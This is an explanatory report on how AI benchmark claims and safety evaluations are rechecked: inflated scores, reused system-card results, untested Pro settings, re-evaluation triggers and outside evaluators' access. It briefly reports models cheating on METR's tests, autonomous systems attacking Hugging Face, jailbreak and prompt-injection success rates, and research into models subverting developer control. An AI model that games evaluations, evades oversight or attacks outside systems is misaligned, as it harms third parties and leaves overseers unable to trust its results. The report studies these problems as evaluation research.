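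The developers had watched the scores during training, and nothing looked odd. The GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% over the later part of training, while scores rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions. A developer can therefore inflate a score by accident and believe it is accurate.

The developers withdrew the GPQA scores, and there is no corrected number to replace them. They recalculated the averages without GPQA for every model in the comparison and found that the relative rankings did not change. They also withdrew a group of supposedly held-out tests because it had included GPQA. It is unknown how much of the 11-point rise came from the leaked questions. Finding out would require either a second training run without the leaked questions or new questions of the same difficulty.

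Outsiders read Soofi S's training data rather than retesting the model. They could do this only because the developers had published the data. Most commercial developers keep their training data private, so a similar mistake in their models would have to be found some other way.

The same team had earlier corrected a score that was far too low. Soofi S got 9.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems because the test software cut off its answers before it had finished. When the developers allowed longer answers, it got 79.4%. They also reran the other models under the new settings, which raised a comparable Nvidia model from 5.6% to 64.0%. If they had corrected only their own score, Soofi S would have appeared to lead the Nvidia model by 73.8 percentage points instead of 15.4.

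### Retests that raised a score

Developers pay attention to low scores. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its staff read the records of play and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn.

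When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says that at least once before, a surprisingly low public score had led it to a harness that discarded reasoning.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on hidden games with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize now publishes both figures, labelled. Readers can use the standard harness results to compare companies under the same minimal conditions, and customers can use the others to see what they could get with the settings OpenAI recommends.

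The problem was that OpenAI's launch table compared scores from different harnesses. It puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and notes the change of harness in a footnote. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

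Other numbers in the Astra announcement changed within hours of publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's page. Astra's rate of hallucination (making things up) on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest tier fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and has since returned to 87.8%. Some revisions favoured Anthropic, including two scores on a health benchmark.

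OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford pointed out that companies can also rerun a test under different conditions to get the highest score. Both explanations may be true here, and the archived copies are not enough to tell them apart. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the company Snorkel AI, found late changes unsurprising but wants companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

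### Confirmed claims and ARC Prize Verified

Some claims hold up when outsiders test them. Before launching Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI took its ARC-AGI results to ARC Prize, which confirmed them by testing the model on puzzles that xAI could not see. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said in Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* that the foundation had approved the slide xAI showed at the launch. According to The Decoder, Grok 4 scored about 68% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 scored a few weeks later. At the same launch, xAI announced a score of 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam for a version that uses several agents, but that score was not yet on the exam's leaderboard when Scientific American reported on it.

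An early table in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compares systems' scores on public and hidden tasks. Ryan Greenblatt's system had scored 42% on the public tasks, and its 43% on the hidden ones confirmed that result. The score of icecuber, an older competition winner, fell from 39% to 17%. ARC Prize has since said that the public tasks are easier, which explains some of icecuber's fall and makes Greenblatt's result more impressive.

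In November 2025, ARC Prize turned its checks into a formal programme, ARC Prize Verified. It calls a score verified only if its official process produced it on hidden tasks, and developers may display the programme's badge only beside such scores. A panel of outside academics reviews the method, but not each result. ARC Prize's testing policy is to publish results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. AI companies are among its donors, but no sponsor can delay publication. ARC Prize can also strike out a result and announce that it has done so. It does publish poor results, and its *Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that the xAI model scored 2.11% on ARC-AGI-3.

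The programme has limits. ARC Prize chooses which models to test and runs each test only once, so a score near 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000, so the cap evidently has exceptions. The policy also does not require a company to have its model retested if the released version differs from the one ARC Prize tested. ARC Prize itself tested the o3 preview on hidden tasks, but the scores were still not a good guide to the released product.

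### Why cases cannot give a rate

People are more likely to write up a retest when it contradicts a famous number. Suppose that 5% of published scores are badly inflated and that outsiders retest every published score. If they write up 90% of the discrepancies and 5% of the confirmations, then for every 1,000 scores they will publish 45 reports of inflation and about 48 of confirmation. Someone who counted the reports would conclude that about half of all scores were inflated. These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible ones would also make inflation look more common than it is.

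Confirmed results are also a biased sample, because a developer that doubts its score can choose not to request a test. xAI approached ARC Prize with a result it was evidently proud of. Cases like o3 and Soofi S show that inflation happens and are good evidence of how it happens. Estimating how often it happens would require someone to list claims before knowing which would fail.

The closest thing to a list of retested results is Epoch AI's comparison of scores on GPQA Diamond. For each of eight developers, Epoch AI compared the published score of the best model it had already tested with its own score for that model. The published scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch AI's to 2.8 points above, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena differed from the released one, but the model's published GPQA score was still within 3 points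 of Epoch AI's. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

That is reassuring about large exaggerations, but the test could easily miss small ones. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's scores, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points in the developers' favor. Epoch AI's standard errors, of 2 to 3 points, seem to come largely from chance in which questions the benchmark contains. That chance affects both scores in the same way, so it should mostly cancel when they are compared, and a 2-point gap may be stronger evidence of a real difference than the test suggests.

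The comparison covers one model per company on one benchmark and reuses the same public questions. A rerun like this would also have confirmed Soofi S's score.

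## Which safety tests developers repeat when a model changes

Developers also retest their own models, usually when they release a changed version, which can be often. OpenAI added GPT-6 Luna to its GPT-6 Astra system card on 22 September 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists two further updates from October. Repeating every test at that pace would be slow and expensive, so developers repeat some tests and carry over other results, applying the old version's result to the new one.

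### What recent updates repeated

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is fairly typical in treating everyday behaviour and dangerous capabilities differently. OpenAI reran its automated tests of everyday behaviour, which cover disallowed content, harmful requests with images, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Dangerous capabilities fall under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, which sets High and Critical levels in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI kept GPT-5's High rating for biology and chemistry. For the other two areas it gave no scores, reporting only that tests of near-final checkpoints showed no "plausible chance" of reaching High.

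In the reruns, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on hateful and sexual content. GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August version of GPT-5 Instant on every content test but did slightly worse than the October version on four of them. OpenAI would have missed those four declines if it had compared the model only with the August version.

OpenAI repeated more of its tests for dangerous capabilities in 2026. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes biology and cybersecurity results, and its finding on self-improvement comes from final checkpoints instead of near-final ones. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, reports new tests for dangerous capabilities on two models that kept their names. The update applied to ChatGPT but not to the coding tool Codex, so for a while customers were using two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol.

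The cards from that autumn cover everyday behaviour similarly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, both have sections on content, jailbreaks, health advice, false statements and alignment. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covered all three danger areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach High in self-improvement. OpenAI would have missed this change if it had carried over GPT-6 Astra's rating.

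xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reuses the refusal test from Grok 4's card and compares Grok 4, 4.1 and 4.20 in one automated audit. Anthropic did something in between for Claude Opus 4.1, a small update from August 2025. It repeated everyday safety tests and ran automated danger tests, but not the full assessment that Claude Opus 4 had gone through.

| Update | Tests repeated on the new version | What the developer carried over or left out, and why |
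|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Everyday safety, automated danger tests | Full danger assessment, because the improvement was too small to require one |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Content, jailbreaks, images; cybersecurity and self-improvement on near-final checkpoints | High rating for biology, continued from GPT-5 |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Refusals, honesty, alignment audit, danger tests | Most results for the multi-agent mode, with a reason for only one test |
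| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August 2026 | Everyday safety, health, jailbreaks, danger tests | The July safeguards, because the risk ratings came out the same |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Everyday safety, alignment, jailbreaks, danger tests | No danger rating |

### Why an old result might still hold

In the December 2024 system card for its reasoning model o1, OpenAI judged that some safety results from a near-final checkpoint still applied to the version it released. The company had used that checkpoint for its preparedness tests and for red teaming, in which outside experts tried to make the model misbehave. It then trained the model a little further to improve how it followed instructions and formatting requests, but kept the same base model. OpenAI did not repeat the preparedness tests or red teaming on the released version, but it did rerun other tests, including those for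 disallowed content.

This works only if the later training is small and small changes in training produce small changes in whatever the test measures. The second condition is plausible for capabilities, since a model that could not design a virus is unlikely to learn how from a little training on formatting. It is much less plausible for behaviour such as refusals, which a developer can switch on or off with a modest amount of training.

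In one part of xAI's audit, where the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4 cooperated in 16% of cases, Grok 4.1 in 20% and Grok 4.20 in 32%. xAI calls the increase a side effect of getting the model to follow system prompts better. Better instruction-following was also one of the late changes to o1. The Grok results are a reason not to assume that this kind of change is harmless, though they are not evidence that o1 itself got worse.

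Capability and refusals diverged even more sharply in GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts an early version about three points above GPT-6 Astra on a virology test. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, the same version refused only 2.1% of requests on a test where earlier models' checkpoints had refused all of them. OpenAI fixed this before release. Reusing the older results for the early version would have understated its virology score by about three points and overstated its refusal rate by about 98.

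It therefore makes sense that developers usually rerun behaviour tests, which are easy to run and go out of date quickly, and are more willing to carry over capability results. The external red teaming of o1 is the exception, because OpenAI carried over the results even though they at least partly measured behaviour.

The risk of reusing an old result also depends on whether it put the model above or below the threshold. When OpenAI kept GPT-5.1's High rating for biology, it kept the safeguards that come with that rating, so the worst outcome was unnecessary caution. Carrying over a finding that a model is below High is riskier, because an error leaves a dangerous model without those safeguards. If the old model was far below the threshold, a small update is very unlikely to have closed the gap, but a model that was only just below it should be tested again. When a developer reports a verdict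 without scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.1's cybersecurity, readers can't tell whether the margin was large or small.

### Old models tested again beside new ones

System cards also contain retests that nobody announces. A card usually lists the new model's scores next to those of its predecessors, and OpenAI often measures the predecessors again for this purpose. Comparing the GPT-5.5 Instant card from May 2026 with the GPT-5.6 card from August therefore gives two results for the same old models. These are some of them, as the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules:

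| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant, May card | GPT-5.3 Instant, August card | GPT-5.5 Instant, May card | GPT-5.5 Instant, August card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 86.7 | 81.2 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| Sexual content | 85.7 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| Hate | 90.4 | 100 | 82.7 | 100 |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 92.4 | 81.6 | 91.3 | 83.9 |
| Self-harm, with images | 99.3 | 87.1 | 98.2 | 86.8 |

Some scores moved by more than ten points in three months. The two models' scores moved in the same direction in every row, which suggests that the tests or the AI judges had changed rather than the models. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

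The gaps between the two models are more informative. In May, OpenAI marked two of GPT-5.5 Instant's declines, on gore and sexual content, as statistically significant. Both reappeared in August at a similar size (16.4 points in May and 20.8 in August for gore, 5.1 and 5.2 for sexual content). The decline on hate was 7.7 points in May, larger than the one on sexual content, but OpenAI did not mark it as significant, and it was gone in August. The retest results matched OpenAI's significance markings in all three categories, though I would not expect that every time.

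Readers who ignore the warning and compare scores across cards can easily get the trend wrong. On the self-harm conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3% in the May card and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% in the August card, which suggests little change. Within the August card, Sol scored 6.2 points higher than the original GPT-5.5 Instant and 6.6 points lower than that model's June update, which is the version Sol replaced. OpenAI reported the drop from the June update as a significant regression, but said it had seen no increase in bad responses in trials with real users, and released Sol. Both findings may be right, because the simulated conversations are deliberately close to a worst case.

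The August card is less helpful on health advice. OpenAI compares Sol with the original GPT-5.5 Instant and leaves out the May and June updates, so readers cannot tell how much of Sol's 15.6-point gain on HealthBench Professional was new to customers in August. The health scores for the two older models also match the May card exactly, as do the average lengths of their answers in characters, so OpenAI evidently reused those numbers. That is sensible if neither the model nor the test has changed, but OpenAI does not identify which scores in the card are reused.

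"Comparable" is another word to read carefully. OpenAI uses it when a test finds no statistically significant difference between two models, and some of the tests are small. The scores for extremist content in both cards are all whole numbers out of 53 (50/53 is 94.3%, 49/53 is 92.5% and so on), so the test probably has 53 prompts. The May card uses an exact McNemar test, which looks only at prompts where one model passes and the other fails. Suppose that a new model fails five prompts that the old one passed, and that there are no prompts on which it does better. Its score drops by 9.4 points. If the models were really equally good, the chance of a split at least this lopsided would be

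$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625,$$

which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. OpenAI would call the two models comparable.

Small declines can then add up over several releases, because the card tests each model only against the one before it. In the May card, the scores for sexual content involving minors are 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 90.8% for 5.2, 84.5% for 5.3 and 81.0% for 5.5. OpenAI called the 5.5 score comparable to the 5.3 score. The card has no significance test for the total decline of 11.4 points. OpenAI later fixed the problem. In the August card, the original GPT-5.5 Instant scores 82.9% in this category and its May update scores 99.1%. Also comparing each model with a fixed older version would have made the decline harder to overlook.

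Tests can also be biased in the other direction. OpenAI builds its content tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes the tests hard but favours new models. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 95%, although they are equally safe. GPT-6 Astra's static jailbreak test has some of this problem, since attacking programs wrote its prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI says that the earlier models' low scores are expected. It generated half of the prompts with an attacker that it had not used for training, which is a good check on whether Astra had merely learned the attacks it was trained on but doesn't remove the new model's advantage.

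OpenAI sometimes retests a model after release even when it has no new version to launch. In September 2026, it revised some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the revised tests to the card.

### The strongest setting

A developer can sell the same model in several settings and test only some of them. OpenAI's Pro versions are the best-known case. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3 because the two used the same underlying model. Most Pro versions since then have had no separate safety results either.

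A Pro version runs several attempts at a problem in parallel and combines them or picks the best. If the model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 20% success rate would produce at least one correct answer in eight attempts (an invented number) 83% of the time. The product reaches that figure only if it can always recognise the correct answer, and it gains nothing on a task that the model gets wrong every time. So the effect is large where answers are easy to check, as with a program that either runs or doesn't, and otherwise much smaller. The same calculation applies to refusals. A model that gives in to 2% of harmful requests would produce at least one harmful answer in eight attempts 15% of the time. Whether the user sees it depends on whether the selection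 step favours helpful or cautious answers.

In March 2026, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, reported that OpenAI appeared to have published no safety tests for its Pro models. They had noticed this by accident, when an AI agent spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary model. GPT-5.2 Pro scored a surprisingly high 78.3% on questions about scientific figures, and they could find no published safety result to compare it with. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking, not Pro. OpenAI then released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Pro beat both Google's and Anthropic's best models of the time on four of five capability benchmarks, so the strongest system on the market appeared to have no public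 safety tests.

A prominent correction, added soon afterward, said that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra machinery on top rather than a separate model, that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, and that others had complained about it before. The paper kept its main conclusion because users, including malicious ones, get the whole system. OpenAI itself lists Pro separately and charges far more for it, presumably because it is better. The paper called it very unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mostly because OpenAI's filters also cover it.

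OpenAI treats results for the underlying model as a stand-in for results for Pro. One commenter on the post gives the likely reasoning: a user could already build a crude Pro by querying the ordinary model many times and having a model choose the best answer, so OpenAI must have made sure that the ordinary model is safe even when used this way. This is a good argument if the testers tried something similar. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that it tried several methods of getting the most out of the model, but also that its results are a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a model is above a threshold, but not that a stronger setting stays below one.

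OpenAI has tested the Pro setting as well as the ordinary model at least once. According to its GPT-5 card, quoted in the correction, it did so for biology because the ordinary model was near the High threshold and parallel attempts can raise scores. This seems right, because the ordinary model's results are a less reliable guide to Pro's rating the closer they are to a threshold. Once the ordinary model has crossed a threshold, Pro needs the same safeguards anyway, and the only open question is whether Pro reaches the next level. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, the highest level, in cybersecurity, so a Pro test can no longer change that rating, although it could still show that the safeguards need to be stronger.

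By contrast, Google DeepMind published a separate model card in August 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a setting that also explores several lines of thought in parallel. The card included tests of the setting itself for dangerous capabilities.

xAI's practice with Grok 4.20 falls between the two. Customers can use the model as a single agent or as several agents working together, and xAI tested the single agent unless it stated otherwise. It gives results for both modes on six measures. They tie on two, the multi-agent mode is slightly better on one, and it is worse on three. The largest difference is in overconfidence, where the typical gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 19 points for one agent and 26 for several. So the single-agent scores are a decent guide to the other mode, but not a perfect one.

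xAI reports no multi-agent results for the two tests in which the model acts with tools. The single agent carried out 30% of openly malicious tasks in one of them, and attackers' hidden instructions succeeded 33% of the time in the other. The alignment audit and all the tests of dangerous capabilities also cover only the single agent. xAI explains just one omission, that of an honesty test whose instructions would have interfered with those of the individual agents. That technical obstacle is real, but it does not obviously apply to multiple-choice questions about virology.

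OpenAI also sometimes tests a stronger setting than most people use. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in cybersecurity based on runs at very high reasoning effort, although it deploys the model at low effort. For the August update of GPT-5.6, it measured capabilities at maximum effort and everyday safety at the lowest effort, because most people use ChatGPT at that setting. Testing capabilities this way is cautious, but the card's everyday safety scores do not cover what happens when paying users raise the effort with a slider.

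### When companies require themselves to test again

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that set conditions for re-evaluating their models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It also required tests every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools.

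In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It also acknowledged in the same review that standard techniques might have produced slightly better model performance in some tests, and judged that the risk from both issues was minimal. The delay involved a clear rule, but the possible weakness in testing matters more because weak testing makes a dangerous capability look smaller than it is.

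The policy that Anthropic published with this disclosure kept the fourfold trigger and lengthened the interval to six months' worth of improvements. Both counted from the last model that had gone through a full assessment, so small updates could add up to a new one. If a company releases five updates, each with 1.35 times the effective compute of the one before, the fifth has about 4.5 times the effective compute of the starting model ($1.35^5$). A trigger that compared each model only with its predecessor would never go off. Under Anthropic's policy, the company did not have to give Claude Opus 4.1 a full assessment, but it voluntarily ran the automated danger tests.

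Version 3.0, from February 2026, relies more on a schedule, committing Anthropic to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. A new report may not require rerunning a particular test, since it can use old results where the company thinks they still apply.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead covers any new or changed deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include small updates that prove unexpectedly capable and changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model. The wording in the GPT-5.1 card comes from this version. Google DeepMind made a similar change. In May 2024 it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months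 of fine-tuning progress. Its September 2025 framework calls for a new risk assessment when a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

The newer rules track danger more closely than effective compute, which is a rough proxy because better tools can make a model more dangerous without any extra training. But the newer rules also leave more to the company's judgment. Someone has to do a little testing or guess whether an update has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and a team that expects no change can conclude that no test is necessary. Outsiders can't check the older trigger either, because companies rarely publish their effective compute. With a fixed deadline, anyone can see whether a report due by August has appeared and measure a delay of even three days.

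### What a gap in a card can show

When a model card omits a test, the developer may have skipped the test or run it without reporting it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, said it had already done the safety testing, and published the card about three weeks later. In their post on GPT-5.4 Pro, Mahajan and a co-author allow that OpenAI may have tested Pro internally, although they would bet that it did not run a full set of tests.

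Many gaps have an ordinary explanation. For example, OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests because they were too easy. The October card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna has no section on unsafe requests to agents among its content tests, although the cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra both have one. OpenAI may have thought the update was too small to matter in that area, or the test may not have been ready for those models. A bad result is also possible, but the list of contents gives no reason to think it more likely than the other two explanations.

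As in Dye's model of silence, a missing result is more suspicious when readers know that the test exists, that the company can run it on this kind of system, and that it used to publish the result. OpenAI's biology test of the GPT-5 Pro setting shows that OpenAI could run the test on such a system and published the result. It does not show that OpenAI repeated the test for later Pro versions, so the lack of later results is good evidence that information is missing but only weak evidence that OpenAI withheld a rerun.

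A card can also mention a test but give few details about it. STREAM, a reporting standard that a group of researchers published in August 2025, lists what developers should report about chemical and biological tests. The list includes what threat a test represents, how they built it, which version of the model they tested and how hard they tried to get the model to succeed. It also includes the scores, a human baseline, and the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. The GPT-5.5 Instant card gives a fair amount of this information for its virology test, which has 350 unpublished questions from an outside organisation and a median expert score of 22.1%. GPT-5.1's cybersecurity finding includes little of it beyond the verdict and the fact that the developer tested a near-final checkpoint. STREAM covers only how developers report tests, so a developer could follow it fully while describing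 a two-year-old test.

Developers can also repeat a test but keep an old, more reassuring conclusion. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI writes that the model does worse than people on CloningScenarios, a set of questions about genetic cloning, but the card's table shows Grok 4.20 at 67% and the human baseline at 60%. The statement would be true of Grok 4, which scored 45%, so it may be left over from an earlier draft or card.

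## Who outside a company can repeat its tests, and on what terms

xAI printed the numbers that contradicted its sentence about genetic cloning in the same card, so any reader could catch the mistake. To find a mistake in the numbers themselves, somebody outside the company has to run the test again. That person needs the same version of the model, the same settings and tools, the same questions and marking rules, and the same safeguards, on or off as they were in the original test. It also helps to see the model's raw reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A failed attempt may be a refusal, a lack of ability or a deliberately poor performance, and the final answer alone often doesn't reveal which.

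METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had much of this access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but paying customers get much less.

| What a repeat needs | What a customer usually gets | What METR got for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The tested version | A named product, until the company changes or retires it | The final checkpoint |
| The harness | The company's public tools, or a home-made harness | A setup guide written for outside assessors |
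| Safeguards off | No | A "railfree" version |
| Raw reasoning | A summary or nothing | Yes |
| The company's unpublished results | No | Some benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents |

A customer can therefore repeat most of the benchmarks in a launch announcement, but usually needs the developer's permission to repeat the tests behind a finding that a model falls below a danger threshold. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a commercial product's safeguards can hide what the model could do without them. Limits on how fast customers may send requests can also prevent them from collecting enough runs for a reliable result.

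Models that anyone can download are the exception, because a tester can keep the exact version permanently and train it to stop refusing requests. METR lists 15 reports on its evaluations, and the developer took part in 12 of them. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide the access that evaluators receive into three levels. They designed the levels to match three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

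| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the company discloses | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with raw reasoning or without safeguards | Little, such as yes-or-no statements about its own results | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model on new data and see the probability of each word it might produce | Test methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | A large jump in capability |
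| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Full test reports and transcripts | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI disclosed more than the minimum. At AL1, an evaluator can test the company's model but usually can't repeat the company's own tests, because the company hasn't explained how it ran them. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, which was useful, but METR had to trust OpenAI's comparison. Proper replication becomes possible only at AL2, where the company describes its methods.

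The word probabilities available at AL2 also make a repeat more precise. If a model gets question $i$ right with probability $p_i$, its score on a fixed set of $n$ questions varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Suppose a model always gets 120 of 200 questions right and gets each of the other 80 right half the time. Its average score is 80%, but a single run will typically be off by about 2.2 percentage points. A customer who sees only the answers needs 20 runs to reduce that error to half a point. An evaluator who can read the probability of each answer can calculate the average without this noise in one pass through the questions. This works for multiple-choice questions that the model answers immediately. If the model reasons first, the probability of its answer depends on that reasoning, which varies between runs, so the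 evaluator still has to run it many times.

### A week with the model

Outside evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In a few days, evaluators can run tests they already have and look for obvious weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, build a suitable harness or rerun tests that failed. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, where a broken harness lowers the score and makes the model look safer than it is, and evaluators don't have time to find the fault.

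A longer window also has a drawback, since the developer may keep training the model during those 20 days, in which case the evaluator's results will describe an earlier version than the one released. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey of AI companies (2025) that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. This lets evaluators develop their tests on the early version and repeat them on the late one, if they receive the late one in time.

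Evaluators could also keep testing a model after its release, when there is no launch to delay. This requires stable access, Charnock and colleagues' term for keeping the same model available to evaluators even after an update replaces it. Stable access would also make it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs, because outsiders could do more runs themselves.

### Who approves the results

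Outside testers can publish their work on OpenAI's models, but they must sign non-disclosure agreements and get the company's written approval first, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes excerpts from the contracts. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contracts treat the outputs of any unreleased model as confidential, and "unreleased" applies to each version and snapshot separately.

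Suppose a tester finds that an early checkpoint refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and that the released version refuses 90%. One of the excerpts exempts results from public versions from confidentiality, so the tester could probably publish the 90% figure. But the tester would need OpenAI's approval to publish the 99% figure, because the public never had that checkpoint, and without it readers cannot tell that the refusal rate fell. Another part of the excerpts lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model may well be off the market by then.

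METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a similar agreement. Its report gives no firm figure for the model's abilities because the model cheated so often. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says both sides informally understood that this review would cover confidentiality and not conclusions about risk, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on unpublished information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

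Even an unused veto can reduce a report's value, because readers of a favourable report can't tell whether the company cut an unfavourable paragraph. METR's note largely removes that doubt for this one evaluation, but the doubt remains when an evaluator publishes nothing about its terms.

Money is a more familiar worry, and the contracts deal with it fairly well. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, never makes payment depend on the results, and says some decline. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. I think access influences evaluators more than money does, because an evaluator that embarrasses a company can more easily do without the company's fee than without access to its next unreleased model.

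### Embedded assessments at OpenAI

Evaluators have recently begun working inside a company's offices. The idea gained support after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and on 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

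On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their assignments differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice from their reasoning.

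- METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can choose its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement.

- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high mark without doing the task as intended).

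- Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's assignment comes closest to repeating a company's tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, can read selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also run some of their own tests on a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work.

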